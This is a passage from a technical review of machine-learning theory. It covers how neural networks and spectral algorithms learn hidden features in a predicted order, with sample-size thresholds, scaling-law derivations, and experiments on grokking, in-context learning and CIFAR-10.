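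The second step multiplies the hidden features in pairs and takes a weighted sum of the products, using another set of random weights, to get a single number h. The label is y = g(h), where the readout g is a function such as tanh.

To find the hidden features, the algorithm computes the label-weighted operator with the degree-k polynomials as the representation, and takes its leading eigenvectors. The d^ε features share the variance of the label, so each contributes an eigenvalue of about d^(−ε/2). The matrix has about d^k rows, and averaging over only n examples gives it noise eigenvalues of up to about √(d^k/n). The features stand out from the noise when

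n > d^(k+ε)

Counting unknowns gives the same answer, since d^ε features with about d^k weights each have about d^(k+ε) weights in total. Neural LoFi's general threshold also reduces to this expression.

That threshold depends on a noise floor, the largest error that sampling causes in the label correlation of any remaining candidate. Dandi and colleagues bound it by about r√(D(r)/n), where r is a chosen scale of variance. The residual effective dimension, D(r), is the sum of λⱼ/(λⱼ + r) over the residual eigenvalues λⱼ, which roughly counts the residual directions with variance above r. A feature with label correlation ρ exceeds the noise floor when n > r²D(r)/ρ², and this sample size is its emergence threshold. For the two-level target, r is about 1, D(r) about d^k and ρ about d^(−ε/2), which gives d^(k+ε).

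A fixed kernel cannot learn the hidden features. If it treats all input directions alike, it must fit the label directly as a polynomial of degree 2k, and there are about d^(2k) independent polynomials of that degree. Dandi and colleagues show that kernel regression does no better than a constant guess if the number of examples falls short of d^(2k) by any fixed power of d. Ignoring constant factors, for k = 2, d = 100 and ε = 1/2, the kernel needs 100 million examples and the layered method needs 100,000.

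Once the algorithm has the 10 hidden features, it needs little data to learn the second level, because it only has to weigh about 100 pairwise products. Any sample large enough for the first level is more than large enough for the second, so both become learnable at the same sample size, even though the algorithm must compute them in order.

For this target, the d^(k+ε) figure is still partly a conjecture. Tabanelli and colleagues prove, for ε < 1/3, that the matrix has the right values along the true feature directions, but using this result to find the features would require already knowing those directions. They conjecture that its leading eigenvectors recover the same directions. Dandi and colleagues write that Neural LoFi "provably recovers" the hidden features at this scale, but their theorem also controls the matrix only along the true directions. It replaces the Hermite polynomials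 with random nonlinear features, which is closer to a real network.

Simulations support the predicted scale. Dandi and colleagues ran Neural LoFi with k = 2, ε = 1/2, a tanh readout and d = 80, 100, 120 and 140. With few examples, the test error stayed at its baseline and the features the algorithm found barely overlapped with the hidden ones. Near n = d^2.5 examples, the error dropped and the overlap rose sharply. At d = 100 with a million examples, the ten leading eigenvalues were clearly separated from the bulk.

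This is better evidence for the transition than for the exponent. From d = 80 to d = 140, d^2.5 grows by a factor of 4.1, d² by 3.1 and d³ by 5.4, and the transition at these sizes is too gradual to distinguish these growth rates easily. The theorems also do not cover ε = 1/2, and the algorithm was given the number of features to keep.

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about gradient descent on a three-layer network. The innermost weights stay at their random starting values, the middle weights get one gradient step, and then the output weights are trained. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in a few quadratic features, the network recovers all of those features from about d⁴ examples. Kernel methods need about d^(2p), which is more when p is at least 3.

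The theorem's error bound is small only for very large d. With r features, the bound contains a term r^(p+2)/d^(1/6), which for r = 2 and p = 3 falls below 1 only when d exceeds a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Fu and colleagues also assume that the features matter about equally, so their result does not show which are learned first.

### Features of unequal strength

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, obtain an order by making some features stronger than others. They keep the first level, writing q for its degree, and simplify the second to a weighted sum of squares:

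h = (1/√2) Σ λᵢ (hᵢ² − 1), with |λᵢ| = Z i^(−γ)

Here hᵢ is the i-th hidden feature, and each λᵢ has a random sign. The exponent γ sets how steeply the strengths fall. The constant Z keeps the variance of h at 1, so 1/Z² is the sum of i^(−2γ) over all the features.

Feature i now contributes an eigenvalue of size Z i^(−γ), up to a constant, against the same noise as before, √(d^q/n). It stands out when n exceeds

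nᵢ ≈ d^q i^(2γ) / Z²

With γ = 0.4, the tenth feature is about 40% as strong as the first, so learning it takes 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as many examples. With γ = 0, all features are equally strong and the threshold is again d^(q+ε).

The table applies the formula to a task with d = 400, q = 2 and 20 hidden features, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Feature | Examples needed, γ = 0.4 | Examples needed, γ = 1 |
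|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 million | 0.26 million |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 2.7 million | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 4.8 million | 26 million |
| 20 | 8.3 million | 102 million |

When the total variance is fixed, a steeper decline in feature strength makes the network learn the first feature earlier and the last one later, because the strong features take a larger share of the variance.

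In simulations with d = 400 and γ = 0.4, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues tracked eight of the 20 features, including the first and the last. The features appeared in order of strength, near the predicted sample sizes. Once a feature had appeared, the error in its direction shrank as 1/n, as predicted. The transitions were gradual, so those of neighbouring features overlapped. A further experiment at d = 800 compared the average overlap with the number of features that should have crossed their thresholds. The measured curve was a smoothed version of the predicted staircase, with the right scale. Results with a tanh readout were similar, though the smoothing was more noticeable at small d.

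These experiments measure how much of each true direction lies in the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors together. The theorem makes the stronger claim that each eigenvector lines up with its own feature.

### Why an order needs two bounds

To prove that an algorithm learns the first feature before the tenth, we need an upper bound on the number of examples required for the first and a lower bound for the tenth, meaning a sample size at which the algorithm still fails to find it. If the first feature's upper bound is below the tenth's lower bound, there are sample sizes at which the algorithm has found the first feature but not the tenth. Upper bounds for both features are not enough, because a sufficient number of examples may be far larger than the number actually needed. For example, if we could prove only that 0.75 million examples are enough for the first feature and 4.8 million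 for the tenth, the tenth might still appear at 0.5 million, before the first.

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that if n is much larger than nᵢ, the i-th eigenvector aligns with the i-th feature, up to an error of order nᵢ/n. They also prove that the alignment fails if n is smaller than nᵢ by a factor of d^δ, for any fixed δ > 0.

The standard tool for such proofs, the Davis–Kahan theorem, is too weak here. It bounds how far noise can tilt an eigenvector by the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. With γ = 0.4, the tenth eigenvalue is about 27 times its gap to the eleventh, if the two have the same sign. The theorem would therefore require roughly 27², or 700, times as much data as the formula does.

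Wortsman Zurich and colleagues get around this by splitting the tilt into two parts. The part towards other hidden features depends on the small gap, but the noise linking any two given directions is only of order 1/√n. The part away from all the hidden features involves much larger noise, √(d^q/n), but this is divided by the eigenvalue rather than the gap. This second part dominates, and it becomes small once n is well above nᵢ.

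The two bounds leave a gap, because the upper bound requires n to exceed nᵢ by a factor that grows with d, however slowly, and the lower bound applies only when n is smaller than nᵢ by a factor of at least d^δ. The theorem therefore does not separate the first and tenth features, whose thresholds differ by a factor of 6.3 at every d. The evidence for that factor is the formula and the simulations. The theorem does separate the first feature from feature number d^(ε/2), for example, because their thresholds differ by d^(γε), a power of d. The lower bound also applies only to this algorithm, so it leaves open whether another method could find the weak features sooner.

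Wortsman Zurich and colleagues add that the same reasoning covers the case of equal strengths. That would establish the d^(q+ε) scale for a version of the two-level target. Tabanelli and colleagues, a team with three of the same authors, still treat the corresponding step as a conjecture for their own target, whose second level has random weights.

### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

The thresholds also predict how the total error falls. Solving the formula for i gives the number m of features that the algorithm finds with n examples:

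m ≈ (Z² n / d^q)^(1/(2γ))

The features it has missed leave an error equal to their share of the variance, which is Z² times the sum of i^(−2γ) over all i > m. If γ > 1/2, this sum shrinks in proportion to m^(1−2γ). Substituting m gives

error ∝ n^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

With γ = 1 the exponent is −1/2. Four times as much data doubles the number of features found, which halves the error.

With γ = 1 and a very large number of features, this curve starts with large steps, which later become too small and too close together to see. The first feature accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. After the first feature appears, the error stays at about 39% until the sample has grown fourfold. The tenth feature appears with only 23% more data than the ninth, and it lowers the error from 6.4% to 5.8%.

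This calculation treats each feature as either missing or perfectly learned, but each feature the algorithm has found still contributes an error of order d^q/n. The errors from m such features add up to a total with the same exponent as the error from the missing features. The exponent is therefore poor evidence of whether the error curve is made up of sharp steps. Fixed kernels whose eigenvalues follow a power law also produce power-law error curves, without learning any new features.

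If γ < 1/2, the many weak features hold most of the variance. The theorem then implies that the share of the variance the algorithm explains grows as (n/N)^(1/(2γ) − 1), where N = d^(q+ε) is roughly the sample size that reveals every feature. With γ = 0.4 the exponent is 0.25, so with N/16 samples the algorithm explains about half of the variance, though it has found only about one feature in 32.

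The proofs depend on both γ and the readout g. A nonlinear g must have mean zero and a nonzero average slope, and in every case the number of features must not grow too quickly with d.

| Readout g | γ | Recovery thresholds | Error curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Above or below 1/2 | Theorem | Theorem |
| Nonlinear | Below 1/2 | Theorem | Theorem |
| Nonlinear | Above 1/2 | No theorem | Conjecture |

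The conjectured case, which has a nonlinear readout and an error that falls as a power of n, is the closest to practice. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues cite numerical evidence for it, but the only nonlinear experiment whose settings they list uses γ = 0.4. With the identity readout, they vary γ from 0 to 1 and find that larger values spread the recovery over a wider range of sample sizes.

### Hidden directions in the input itself

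A shallower kind of target allows stronger proofs. In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input only through a few hidden directions w₁, w₂ and so on. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study labels of the form

y = Σ aᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ·x) + noise, with aᵢ ∝ i^(−γ)

This target is called hierarchical only because its directions differ in importance. No feature is built from another, so the model involves no depth.

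Direction i becomes detectable at a sample size of order d i^(2γ). This is the formula for the two-level target with d in place of d^q, because the algorithm now searches among d input directions instead of about d^q polynomials. Dandi and colleagues obtain the same scale by substituting an effective dimension of d and label correlations proportional to i^(−γ) into Neural LoFi's general threshold.

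Defilippis and colleagues also show that no method can make the error in the hidden directions fall at a faster rate, even with unlimited computing time. A simple spectral method reaches this rate without knowing the functions gᵢ or the exponent γ. The error curve is therefore a property of the task. The lower bound of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues could not establish this for the two-level target.

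The transitions are also easier to tell apart. The number of directions stays fixed while d and n grow in proportion, so each direction has its own critical value of n/d. Two directions can then have distinct transitions even if their thresholds differ only by a constant factor.

These results assume conditions under which only the strength of the features determines the order in which they are learned. Every gᵢ is an even function, which removes any linear correlation with the label, and all of them have second-order correlations of similar size. If the second-order correlation vanishes, the thresholds and the error rate of efficient algorithms change and depend on the target's noise sensitivity exponent. A strong feature whose correlation with the label is hard to detect could presumably appear after a weaker feature that is easier to detect.

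Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study gradient descent on the same kind of target. They analyze networks with quadratic activations under an idealized continuous-time version of training that uses each example once. The order in which features are learned is therefore an order in both training time and amount of data. Defilippis and colleagues instead hold the training set fixed, which isolates the effect of its size. Tabanelli and colleagues also cite Montanari and Wang's *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) among work on what learning algorithms can recover in multi-index models.

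### Comparison with Recursive Feature Machines

Recursive Feature Machines adapt their kernel to the task. They fit a predictor by kernel regression and compute its gradient with respect to the input at each example. They then average the outer product of each gradient with itself, which gives a matrix that is large in the directions in which the prediction changes most. This matrix defines a new kernel, and the cycle repeats. Neural LoFi correlates the labels with the features directly, without fitting a predictor.

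Dandi and colleagues compare Neural LoFi with the Recursive Feature Machine on a quadratic target that depends on a fixed number of hidden directions. They prove that Neural LoFi recovers these directions once n is much larger than d log d. For one round of the Recursive Feature Machine with a purely quadratic kernel, they prove that the hidden directions account for a vanishing share of the gradient matrix's trace if n is smaller than d² by any fixed power of d.

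The hidden directions can be easy to find even when their share of the total is small. For example, with one hidden direction, d = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the kernel predictor is close to a multiple of an empirical quadratic form, whose matrix entries are sample averages of y times the degree-two polynomials of the input. The hidden direction contributes an eigenvalue of 1 to this matrix. Noise contributes about a thousand eigenvalues, mostly around 0.1 in size, whose squares add up to 10. The gradient matrix is proportional to the square of the predictor's matrix, so the hidden direction contributes only about 9% of the gradient matrix's trace but still produces by far its largest eigenvalue.

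In this model the two methods start from almost the same matrix, and Neural LoFi does better because it keeps only the leading eigenvectors. The proposition does not rule out that a Recursive Feature Machine with the same cut-off would also succeed with far fewer than d² examples. It does not cover later rounds, which might amplify the leading direction. It also assumes the gradients are averaged over fresh examples, whereas in practice the method may reuse the training set.

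The result for the two-level target is weaker still. Dandi and colleagues prove that kernel regression predicts nothing useful with fewer than about d^(2q) examples. They therefore expect that the deep version of the Recursive Feature Machine cannot find the hidden features below this scale, but say that a proof would have to control how errors carry over between rounds. The quadratic example is another reason for caution, because its predictor is also nearly useless below d² examples, yet the predictor's gradients can still point in the right direction.

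### Limits of the solvable models

Independent Gaussian inputs have the same variance in every direction, and all Hermite polynomials of a given degree have the same kernel norm. The candidate features in these models therefore have equal kernel norms, so label correlation alone determines the order. In natural data, some patterns vary far more than others, and Neural LoFi predicts a trade-off between a feature's correlation with the labels and its kernel norm, but the theorems do not test this trade-off.

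They barely test the role of the residual space either. With d = 400 and q = 2, there are 80,200 candidate polynomials, and removing 20 features leaves 80,180. The noise floor hardly changes from one feature to the next, so computing it once at the start would give the same predicted order. A test of the residual spectrum needs data in which removing a feature noticeably changes the eigenvalues that remain.

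**A hierarchy known in advance.** The algorithm of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues is given the degree q and the number of hidden features. Tabanelli and colleagues' algorithm is meant to infer both from the spectrum, but it still searches among Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. Neural LoFi uses random features, which remove the need to list the polynomials but require a very wide layer. For quadratic features, the theorem requires a width that grows faster than d². A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 inputs and therefore about 4.7 million quadratic polynomials. Dandi and colleagues expect that their bound on the width can be improved.

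**Layer-wise algorithms.** The spectral methods finish one layer before starting the next, and their thresholds do not include training time. Defilippis and colleagues show that their spectral method can also be interpreted as gradient descent on a modified loss with a very small learning rate. For the two-level target, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues say only that earlier work suggests a link to gradient descent. Fu and colleagues also train their network's layers separately. None of these theorems gives the sample size a deep network would need to learn a given feature if all its layers were trained together.

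## Experiments on trained networks with known features

Researchers test whether ordinary networks also learn in a predicted order by training them with gradient descent on artificial tasks whose useful features are known in advance, and recording when each feature or skill appears.

### Polynomials in order of their eigenvalues

The most direct test comes from Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. They start with a formula for the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel when the inputs are roughly Gaussian but vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data, and the eigenvalue of such a product is

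λ ≈ c_k · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

Here γᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i, αᵢ is the polynomial's degree in that direction, k is the total degree, and c_k depends on the kernel. Suppose c₁ = c₂ = 1, the strongest direction has variance 0.2, and a faint one has variance 0.02. A quadratic function of the strongest direction then has eigenvalue 0.04, and a linear function of the faint one has eigenvalue 0.02. The network should learn the quadratic function first, so degree alone does not determine the order.

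Karkada and colleagues then asked whether these eigenvalues also predict training times in networks whose features change. They trained each network, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, on a single polynomial, with fresh examples at every step. The inputs were either Gaussian vectors with 200 entries or images from CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic counterpart of CIFAR-10. They measured training time as the number of steps until the squared error fell to 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate.

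This time grew as λ^(−1/2), so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long. When Karkada and colleagues rescaled the network so that its features barely moved, the exponent changed to −1, as fixed-kernel theory predicts, and the same polynomial would take 100 times as long. Feature learning therefore narrowed the differences in learning time without changing the order. Varying the width, depth, batch size, learning rate and spread of the variances did not change the exponent of −1/2. Pushing the network further into the feature-learning regime gave an exponent of about −0.4, which they suspect depends on the training settings.

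A two-layer linear network may explain the square root. Suppose the input has variance λ and the target is the same input rescaled to variance 1, so the correlation between them is √λ. When the weights start small, the strength u of the learned function follows du/dt = 2u(√λ − λu). It therefore grows at an initial rate of 2√λ and appears after a time of order 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor. If only the output weight learns, the error shrinks at a rate of λ.

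The experiment supports an ordered spectrum. It also fits Neural LoFi in one respect, because the networks learned functions with small kernel norms first (a target with variance 1 has kernel norm 1/√λ). But it does not test the residual spectrum. Each network had only one polynomial to learn, so there was no earlier feature to remove. The eigenvalues came from the kernel at the start of training and did not depend on the labels. All the targets had the same variance, so the experiment did not vary how strongly a given function contributed to the labels.

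Kalvankar's fully connected networks on the circle also learned low frequencies first when one target combined several waves. The attention block did not follow this order, so the order may depend on the architecture.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used sparse parities to build a task in which a single network can learn many unrelated skills. The input consists of control bits, which indicate the current subtask, and a string of random task bits. Each subtask has its own small set of task bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are on. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law, so some occur much more often than others.

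The network's error on each subtask stays near chance and then drops sharply, first on the frequent subtasks. The average error falls smoothly because it combines many drops at different points. Michaud and colleagues found this pattern as they increased training time, the amount of data and the size of the network, so this is one of the few experiments that cover all three kinds of order.

However, the result is weak evidence for any particular theory, because most theories of gradient descent would predict that frequent skills come first. If a subtask makes up a share p of the examples, it contributes a share p of the average gradient. Under a fixed kernel that treats the subtasks as unrelated, the subtask's eigenvalues are proportional to p, so its learning time is proportional to 1/p. If frequencies fall as i^(−1.4), the tenth subtask is 25 times as rare as the first and takes 25 times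 as long to learn.

The simplest form of Neural LoFi cannot predict the order in which a network learns parity subtasks. Suppose each subtask uses three bits, written as +1 or −1, so the label is their product. Like the four-way product in the earlier two-layer example, this product contributes nothing to the label-weighted operator on the raw input, no matter how frequent the subtask is. Predicting an order would require applying the theory to a richer representation, such as random nonlinear features that already contain products of bits.

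### Modular arithmetic and its Fourier features

In modular addition, the sum wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. The network trains on part of the addition table and must predict the rest. Researchers use this task to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, then quickly learns to answer those too.

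The useful features are waves on the clock face. If a network computes the sine and cosine of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p for the two inputs a and b, it can multiply them to obtain the corresponding wave for a + b:

cos(2πk(a + b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

By combining several frequencies k, it can then pick out the correct answer.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the modular addition table for p = 61. After training, the matrix W₁ᵀW₁, which shows how the first layer combines its inputs, consisted largely of circulant blocks. Each row of a circulant matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors are waves. The same structure appeared for subtraction, and for multiplication and division after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers to turn these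 operations into addition and subtraction.

They found the same jump without a neural network by running the Recursive Feature Machine, which repeatedly reshapes a kernel using the gradients of its own predictor. This method involves no gradient descent on weights, and it fits the training data exactly at every iteration. Its error on new examples did not improve for about eight iterations. Its accuracy on them then rose rapidly to 100%, and its feature matrix had the same circulant blocks as the networks'.

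During the flat period, the feature matrix moved closer to a circulant matrix at a nearly constant rate. The networks' features also began to improve before their accuracy on new examples did. A sharp rise in performance therefore does not show that a feature appeared suddenly at that moment.

Two further experiments indicate that the features were the bottleneck. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, an ordinary fixed kernel generalized, and did better than the Recursive Feature Machine that had to learn its features. Networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but did not reach it within 3,000 epochs on the original ones.

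Mallinar and colleagues also prove that kernel regression with suitable circulant features, trained on the complete table, computes the answer by this Fourier method. The theorem assumes these features, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes it as a proof that the Recursive Feature Machine learns them.

Both the accuracy and the error of the Recursive Feature Machine changed abruptly over iterations. As the training set grew, accuracy on new examples rose sharply at about 25% of the table, but the error and the alignment of the features changed gradually. This counts somewhat against Neural LoFi, in which transitions occur as the amount of data grows. It does not refute the theory, because finite problems blur such transitions and the theory's threshold does not directly apply to the Recursive Feature Machine.

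If we multiply every number in the addition table by the same nonzero constant modulo a prime p, the table is still correct, but the frequency of each wave changes. No nonzero frequency is therefore easier to learn than another, so these features have no natural order.

Neural LoFi's operator has the same symmetry. On the complete table for p = 61, if the label for one possible answer is centered by subtracting its average, the label-weighted operator has 60 eigenvalues equal to 1/3,721, 60 equal to −1/3,721 and two equal to zero. Its eigenvectors include the waves and arbitrary mixtures of them. A theory that ranks features by eigenvalue cannot rank the waves, so if a network learns some frequencies before others, the cause must be its random starting weights or the random choice of training examples. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* cites a related result by Tomàs Bernal and colleagues (2026),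 who found that the Recursive Feature Machine generalizes on such tasks only if something breaks the symmetry of the data.

The networks may also learn many frequencies together. One frequency is enough in principle, and a network that used only one would need four directions in its input, a sine and a cosine for each of the two input numbers. Mallinar and colleagues construct such a solution, but both the networks and the Recursive Feature Machine ended up with feature matrices of full rank. The networks therefore did not stop after learning the first sufficient feature, although the final matrix does not show when they learned each frequency.

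A model can still learn different tasks one after another. When Mallinar and colleagues trained the Recursive Feature Machine on a + b and a² + b² at the same time, it learned one task much earlier than the other. They number the two tasks in opposite orders in the text and the figure caption, so it is unclear which one the machine learned first.

### Training settings and random seeds

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the time of grokking varies on a fixed task. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for p = 97 and varied the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, using three random seeds for each setting.

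| Weight decay | Steps until the network generalizes (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 ± 864 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 ± 6,064 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 ± 27,091 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 ± 23,618 |
| 0 | Not within 50,000 steps |

The network with the weakest nonzero weight decay took over 16 times as long to generalize as the one with the strongest. The correlations between inputs and labels were the same for every network, so they cannot by themselves determine when a network generalizes. They might still determine the order in which the network learns features, if weight decay delays every feature by the same factor.

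Differences between seeds are a more direct problem for a fixed order. With a weight decay of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 31% of the mean. If two features had average learning times 10% apart and varied independently by this much, their order would often reverse from one run to the next. Karkada and colleagues found very little variation over three trials in their polynomial experiments. Random seeds therefore seem to matter much more in some tasks than in others, though three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of the variation.

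Yang also proposes a signal, computed without labels, of when a representation can first separate into clusters. He fits a set of cluster centres to the network's hidden states, along with a precision β, which is high when the clusters are narrow. If all the centres start at the same point, they can move apart once β exceeds one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix. In all 15 runs of his main grokking experiment, β crossed this value within about 60 steps, including the three runs without weight decay, which never generalized. Crossing may therefore be necessary for grokking, but it cannot be used to predict whether or when grokking will follow.

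Yang trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a frozen language model, Pythia-160M. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For each dictionary entry, he took the 100 words that activated it most and measured the share belonging to their most common part of speech. The entries' ranking after 5% of training had a correlation of 0.41 with their final ranking. Entries in the top tenth at that point ended with an average share of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth.

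So one can partly predict early in a run which entries will respond to a single part of speech. This result concerns how selective each entry becomes. It does not show which features appear first or whether another seed would produce the same ones. The features are also not known in advance, unlike those in modular arithmetic.

### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

Networks can also acquire skills in stages without learning new features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies a simplified form of in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a new task from examples in its input.

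Each input contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by one more x whose y the model must predict. During training, the hidden vector β comes from a fixed pool of tasks. The best strategy for the training data is to work out which tasks in the pool fit the pairs. But a model that does only this does badly on a new β, which it should estimate directly from the pairs.

Turnbull and Simon calculated what kernel regression learns as the number of training inputs grows:

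1. With little data, it predicts from the average β in the pool.
2. With about L²d²/2 inputs, where d is the length of each x, it learns a cubic function, (y₁x₁ + … + y_L x_L)·x_new, with a suitable scaling. The sum in brackets is roughly proportional to β, so this function also works for new tasks.
3. With much more data, it learns polynomials of higher degree that encode the particular tasks in the pool. Its predictions move towards those tasks, and its error on new ones rises.

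For L = 7 and d = 5, the formula in the second stage gives about 600 inputs. Kernel regression matched the calculated error curves for up to 50,000 inputs. To reach the third stage, Turnbull and Simon trained networks in the fixed-kernel regime on far more data. In one experiment, the error on new tasks fell as the number of inputs grew from about 100,000 to a million, and rose again after about 10 million.

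The ability to handle new tasks thus appears and later fades in a model whose kernel never changes. So neither learning in ordered stages nor gaining an apparently sophisticated skill is evidence of feature learning. But the calculation covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, which is far simpler than what language models do in context. Turnbull and Simon also note that feature learning lets a model acquire the same ability more efficiently.

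Turnbull and Simon also tested the order in transformers, which do learn features. They kept the pool at 256 tasks but changed its fourth-order statistics, which should drive memorization in a symmetric pool. Transformers trained on an ordinary Gaussian pool learned to generalize, then began to memorize. When the fourth-order statistics were reduced to 30% of their usual size, memorization started later. When they were removed, the transformers continued to generalize throughout training.

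This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because a fixed-kernel theory predicted which change would delay a later stage in a more complex network. However, each input contains the yᵢ as well as the xᵢ, so changing the pool changed both the inputs and the labels. A theory with a label-dependent spectrum might predict the same delay.

### How to separate a fixed spectrum from a residual one

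None of these experiments keeps the inputs fixed and changes only how much each feature contributes to the labels. Such an experiment would distinguish a fixed kernel from Neural LoFi, because the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel do not depend on the labels.

For example, let the inputs be Gaussian, with variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Let A and B be the degree-two Hermite polynomials of these two directions, each scaled to variance 1. The fixed-kernel eigenvalue of B is 100 times smaller than that of A, by the formula of Karkada and colleagues. The corresponding eigenvalues of Neural LoFi's operator on the raw inputs are proportional to each polynomial's coefficient in the label multiplied by the variance of its direction.

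| Label | Fixed kernel | Neural LoFi eigenvalues (A, B), up to a constant | Neural LoFi order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20A + B | A first | 20, 0.1 | A first |
| A + 20B | A first | 1, 2 | B first |

The inputs and the total variance of the labels are the same in both cases. One would train networks on each label and record the fraction of A and of B the networks learned, since the absolute error would favour the polynomial with the larger coefficient. If the order reversed, a fixed kernel could not explain it. One could vary either training time or training set size, but would have to test them separately.

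A reversal would still not establish that the residual space matters, because the labels also affect the order in other theories. In the linear network above, for instance, a larger coefficient makes a function grow faster.

A test of the residual space would keep B's contribution to the label fixed and change whether the network has other features to learn first. Suppose that the candidate directions have equal variance and an effective dimension of 40, and that the labels depend on 20 of them more strongly than on B. Once Neural LoFi has selected and removed those 20, the residual effective dimension is 20. The emergence threshold is roughly this dimension divided by the square of the label correlation, so B should need about half as many examples as it would with all 40 dimensions present. A control experiment would replace the part of the label that depends on the 20 stronger features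 with random noise of the same variance. Neural LoFi would then have nothing to remove before B, so B's threshold should stay at the higher value.

Under a fixed kernel, the average fraction of B that the network recovers from a given number of examples would be the same in both experiments. But alternating gradient flows would also make B easier to learn once the network has fitted the stronger features, because the residual error is then smaller. To distinguish this from the effect of a smaller residual space, one could vary the number of stronger features while keeping their total contribution to the label variance constant. If B's threshold still depended on how many directions the network had already learned, that would be specific evidence for a residual spectrum.

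## Tests on natural images

The true features of a photograph are unknown, so a predicted order is harder to check here than for polynomials or modular addition. Dandi and colleagues therefore treat the features that Neural LoFi finds in a large set of images as the true ones, then ask how many images the algorithm needs to find them again.

### How many images each feature needs

The task is to tell the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 from its four vehicle classes. Dandi and colleagues first run a fully connected version of Neural LoFi on all 60,000 images and keep the leading eigenvectors of each layer's label-weighted operator as a reference. They then draw 100 random subsets of each size and run the algorithm on each subset. They compare each of the first six eigenvectors with the reference eigenvector in the same position, using the squared overlap, which is 1 if two directions coincide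 and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They keep the random weights that expand each layer's features fixed throughout, so only the choice of images varies.

The predicted thresholds also come from the full set. Each is the sample size at which a direction's label correlation ρ equals the estimated noise floor, which gives n = r²D(r)/ρ², where D(r) is the residual effective dimension. Dandi and colleagues choose r to maximize r²D(r), with r no larger than the largest residual eigenvalue λ. Since r²D(r) increases with r, this always gives r = λ. The threshold then lies between λV/(2ρ²) and λV/ρ², where V is the sum of the residual eigenvalues. So, to within a factor of two, the prediction depends on the residual spectrum only through its largest eigenvalue and its sum.

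The overlaps rise steeply near the predicted thresholds and level off in the predicted order. Dandi and colleagues call their bound "qualitative and not tight" and use it only to estimate the order of magnitude. The formula for the noise floor leaves out an unknown constant and some logarithmic factors from their theorem, and the plotted thresholds treat all of these as 1. The theorem also bounds the noise only from above, so it gives a sufficient number of images rather than a necessary one. It assumes that combinations of the residual eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values, which may not hold for photographs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee agreement this close, which is an empirical finding about one dataset.

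### What the overlap curves can show

The design guarantees part of the agreement because every subset comes from the reference set. Every curve must reach 1 at 60,000 images, even for a direction that is pure noise. The sampling noise in a random subset has a correlation with the noise in the full set of about 0.71 for 30,000 images, 0.41 for 10,000 and 0.1 for 600. A curve that rises at a few hundred images is therefore good evidence of a real direction, but a rise at tens of thousands is much weaker evidence. Using half of the images for the reference and drawing the subsets from the other half would solve this problem.

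Matching eigenvectors by rank causes another difficulty. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors can swap ranks from one subset to the next, and the comparison counts each swap as a failure. A curve can then rise late even if the algorithm has found both eigenvectors. The threshold formula has no term for the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, so it cannot predict such delays.

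In the convolutional version of the experiment, which uses a reference set of 30,000 images, Dandi and colleagues handle swaps by sorting the eight overlaps in each draw from largest to smallest and the eight thresholds from smallest to largest. The first curve therefore follows whichever direction matches best, and that direction may differ between subsets. Sorted curves always appear in order, even when the values are random. For example, if we sort eight random numbers between 0 and 1, the largest averages 0.89, the next 0.78, and the smallest 0.11.

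Because the data are sorted, the convolutional figure can show roughly how many directions have emerged at a given sample size, but not which ones. It therefore cannot support the caption's claim that the criterion predicts the order in which they emerge. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues measured the share of each true direction that lies in the span of the leading eigenvectors. This measure tolerates swaps but still tracks each feature.

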